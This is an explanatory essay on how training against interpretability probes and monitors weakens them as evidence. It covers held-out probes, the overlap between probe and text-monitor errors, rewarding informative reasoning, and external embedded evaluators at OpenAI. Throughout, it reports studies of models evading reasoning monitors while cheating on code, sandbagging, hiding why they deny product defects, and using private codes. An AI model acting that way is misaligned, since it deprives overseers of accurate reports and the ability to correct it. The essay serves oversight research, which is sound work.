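A more conditional defence of training on internals draws on the human brain. People can feel pleased when they merely believe that a distant friend is happy, so something in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward. On this account, the reward changes what people want without directly changing what they believe, so it doesn't corrupt the beliefs it depends on. Language models have no such separation, because training can change all of their weights. Developers could try to update only the weights responsible for goals, but nobody knows whether a model has such weights. Even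 with this separation, if a model already has an undetected way of deceiving people and happens to use it, the reward will make that deception more common.

The harm may also depend on how deep the measured features are. A model can easily change a superficial habit that a probe detects. If the probe detects something the model needs for its own reasoning, hiding it would make the model worse at its task, so training would reward hiding it less. This argument is reasonable, but developers would have to show that their probe detects something of this kind, and several recent studies suggest that probes often detect something shallower.

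### A plan for one probe

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer factual questions. A probe estimates how likely each claim is to be false, and a higher estimate lowers the reward. The probe flags 20% of claims before training and 5% afterwards. The developer wants to know how much of this drop comes from the model making fewer false claims.

The plan starts with a record of everything that each instrument has influenced. It might look like this:

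| Instrument | What it has influenced | What its result can still show |
|---|---|---|
| The reward probe | Every reward | That training lowered its alarm rate |
| A text monitor | The choice of when to stop training | Less than before, because the developers picked a version with few alarms |
| Fact-checkers' labels | The fitting of the reward probe | Little about mistakes in the labels themselves |
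| A second probe, fitted to other labels | Nothing | Whether the improvement extends beyond the reward probe |
| New questions with checked answers | Nothing | How often the model is wrong on such questions |

The record of which instruments have shaped the model prevents anyone from counting those instruments as independent. It should include indirect effects, such as changes to the model's reasoning caused by training on its outputs, which *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also reports. But it can't include influences that nobody noticed, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when their graders received reasoning by mistake. Redwood's test can reveal some of these influences by altering a stored record and checking whether the reward changes.

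Before training begins, the developer sets some instruments aside and measures how often each one misses a false claim. These instruments should differ from the reward probe, for example by reading another layer or learning from other people's labels. If the model has learned to evade only the reward probe, the reserved instruments will still flag its false claims. They may fail too if they make the same mistakes as the probe, as the unused judges did in Wong and colleagues' experiment. A reserved instrument loses value once the developer acts on its result. If the developer adjusts the training until the alarms stop, the instrument has helped to select the model.

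A reserved probe can also go out of date for reasons unrelated to the reward probe. *a necessity check for linear safety probes* quotes a report in which Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training. The developer therefore also needs a comparison run without the reward probe.

After training, the developer measures representation drift on false claims that the trained model wrote. If the reward probe scores them low on the trained model but high on the frozen copy, the activations have changed. If it scores them low on both, it would have missed these claims before training too, and training has selected for the kind of falsehood it misses. The comparison distinguishes the two failures, but the developer needs another way to find the false claims. The copy also lacks any facts the model learned later, so its activations may not distinguish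 true claims from false ones on newer subjects.

The developer then fits a new probe to the trained model. If it works where the reward probe fails, the model still contains the information in another form, and the developer has a usable detector again. This requires many labelled mistakes. If the share of false claims has fallen from 20% to 4%, the developer has to check five times as many claims to collect the same number of false ones. The new probe may fail because it had too few examples, or succeed by detecting something else that accompanies false claims. By Nanda's argument, the developer should also keep the new probe out of any further training.

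### When a probe and a text monitor read the same words

Several working instruments are much less useful if they all miss the same cases. The developer can measure this overlap on claims that people have already checked. If the new probe and a text monitor each miss 200 of 1,000 false claims, and 120 of those misses are the same, the correlation between their misses is 0.5 by the earlier formula. The developer should also count shared false alarms on true claims this way.

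A probe and a text monitor can rely on the same evidence, because the activations the probe reads come from processing the words the monitor reads. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), flattering the user, and bias. Removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as an instruction in the prompt or an admission in the reasoning, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

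They also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the AUC for sandbagging was 0.51, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. For bias it was 0.58, compared with 0.74. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, but the filtered tests support the same conclusion. In such cases, a text monitor could have found much of the probe's evidence by reading the same passages.

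In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered the AUC of probes for malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper concludes that the probes relied on surface features. However, as with Jayabahu's probe, an AUC so far below chance means the probes were still responding to something in the text, even if it wasn't intent.

A prompt's layout can have the same effect as its words. Researchers had used probes to argue that models represent whether they are being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied prompts' layout separately from their purpose and found that the probes mostly responded to the structured format typical of benchmarks.

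Models may hedge more when they are wrong, so the hallucination probe and a text monitor could both learn to treat phrases such as "I think" as signs of error. Training would then teach the model to state falsehoods confidently, and the probe and the monitor would both flag fewer of them. To test for this, the developer can run the probe on a true statement (the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889) and a false one (it opened in 1893), each with and without "I think". If adding the hedge changes the score more than changing the date does, the probe adds little to a text monitor. Because any edit to the text may change the score, the developer can also measure the effect of removing a neutral phrase of the same length.

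Labelled claims reveal only the shared errors they contain. If all the labelled mistakes concern dates and names, the developer learns nothing about errors in medical reasoning.

### Checking the answers against facts

The developer also needs to check the model's answers directly, using sources that played no part in the reward. This can reveal a failure that has affected every probe and monitor at once. If people check 400 claims and find 20 false, the true rate of false claims is probably between 3% and 8%. The checkers should also count the correct claims in each answer, because a model can avoid false claims by saying very little.

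Comparing claims with the facts works less well for claims that nobody can easily check, and 400 claims are far too few to find a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000. The comparison also doesn't show why the model answered as it did, so a model would pass even if it were accurate only on questions that look like a test.

Someone outside the training team should run the final test, with questions the team hasn't seen and a pass mark fixed in advance. Otherwise the team can keep testing versions until one passes. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing, a team that tries five such versions has a 41% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are unrelated. An outsider can prevent this but may still miss the same problems as the team, for example if both use the same text monitor.

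### Rewarding informative reasoning

The hallucination probe loses value as evidence because the reward depends on it. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, published in October 2026, proposes a way to improve a model's written reasoning without putting any monitor in the reward. It rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and output. The score for a pair is

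log P(output | prompt, its own reasoning) − log [average P(output | prompt, each reasoning)],

divided by the length of the output. The average covers all the reasoning texts the model wrote for that prompt.

Suppose the output is the word "yes" and the model wrote four reasoning texts. "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the score is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If all four texts had been "let me think about this", the four probabilities would be equal and the score would be zero.

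The reward stops growing for reasoning that is already among the most informative, so training concentrates on the least informative texts. A penalty also discourages the model from changing how it gets from a given reasoning text to an output. Without the penalty, the model could raise its score by inventing a private code, such as using "let me see" to mean that it was about to cheat.

In the main coding test, researchers trained a model to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor that read its reasoning, then tried to reverse the effects of that training. As a control, they rewarded some models only for writing more.

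| Version | Attempts that cheat | Cheating attempts flagged | Other attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Rewarded for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Rewarded for informative reasoning | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less, since undetected cheating would still have fallen to about 26% at the old detection rate. A follow-up test suggests that the model mainly learned to write reasoning that the earlier version would already have turned into correct code. The method may work less well on a model that lacks such an honest approach.

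In a second test, a customer service model had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. The training reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of cases, and the share of denials the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

Because the reward uses no monitor, developers can still use monitors to check the result. But they can't use the score itself, for a reason that Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express as a sum:

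information about the output = information about the property of interest + information about everything else.

Suppose programs differ only in a variable name, which has 128 equally likely options, and in whether they cheat, which has a 50% chance. The name accounts for 7 bits of information and cheating for 1. Reasoning that reveals only the name provides 7 of the 8 bits, but a monitor looking for cheating still has to guess. Anwar and colleagues therefore describe information about the output as necessary but not sufficient for monitoring.

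Another weakness of the score as evidence is that the model itself does the predicting, and it can read its own code perfectly even if nobody else can. The penalty discourages new codes but not ones the model already had. Developers could test for this by having an unrelated model, or a person, predict the output from the reasoning. If the original model does much better than they do, some of the information is in a form that only that model can use. Dingeto exposed codes in natural language autoencoders in a similar way.

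In one check reported in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, language models from three companies rated the retrained reasoning as clearer and more complete, by 0.18 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That gain is small on the scale, but it is more than half of what the model had lost when researchers trained it to write less. Because the judges agreed, the gain isn't a quirk of one judge, but it could still reflect mistakes that language models share. In another check, removing copies of the answer from the reasoning hardly affected the results, so the model hadn't simply written its answer twice.

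Probes also improved. On one set of harmful requests, a probe's balanced accuracy at predicting whether the answer would be safe rose from 71.4% to 80.2%. But the probe reads activations from a model that has just processed the reasoning, so it may be responding to the same sentences as the text monitors.

The best evidence comes from checks that don't depend on how the reasoning reads. The coding study used hidden tests of the programs to identify cheating. Researchers also cut the reasoning short and measured how much the outcome changed. By this measure, after training, the reasoning had more influence in the coding and customer service tests, but not on the sets of harmful requests. This check will become more important if OpenAI is right that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything could still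 write an explanation that predicts its answer and earn just as high an information reward.

Developers could instead reward reasoning that helps a particular monitor, as one of the three methods tested in *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) does. Training would then use that monitor, so the developers would need different ones for the final check. The paper scores its models on two measures, based on an upper and a lower estimate of how many real influences on the answer the monitor detects. Both measures generally improved, but they sometimes led to different conclusions on individual tasks.

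### Outside readers of a model's internals

OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, that four outside organisations would examine its models from within the company. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in analysing models' internals. According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's main tasks are monitoring training runs, debugging and alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

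This work is useful, but once OpenAI has changed its training in response to a Goodfire probe, the probe's failure to detect a problem is weaker evidence that there is none. This is true even though the people interpreting the probe work for another company. A final test would need tools that had not guided the changes.

Goodfire also has commercial ties to the companies involved. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire and that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, is among its backers. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Goodfire also develops probes, including the detectors in its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), and some of the researchers who built them worked on the earlier studies of training with probes. This is a reason to have a second reader with different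 interests check Goodfire's findings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The other three organisations have tasks closer to an audit. METR, which evaluates advanced models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. This design is better than reviewing alarms, which would miss any case that no monitor flagged. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training encourages models to subvert human control, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

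Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, who can read raw chains of thought and ask for more access, which OpenAI can decline. Transluce controls its report and will say publicly which requests OpenAI declined. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report.

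These terms protect the conclusions better than the evidence behind them. A reader may learn that OpenAI withheld something important but be unable to judge what difference it made. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

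How much access outsiders get matters because they can't reconstruct a model's training from the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. An outsider who receives only the final model can check its answers against facts and fit a new hallucination probe, but can't find out what the original probe influenced or make the comparison with a frozen copy. Those checks require the training records and earlier versions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims. "This probe never affected the reward" would be a suitable claim, because an assessor could use the training code and logs to disprove it.

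Outsiders can make such checks without a special agreement when a developer publishes its training materials. Ai2, a research institute, publishes them for its Olmo models. Goodfire used Ai2's materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test ways of correcting it. Anyone who doubts those results can repeat the training with and without the examples.
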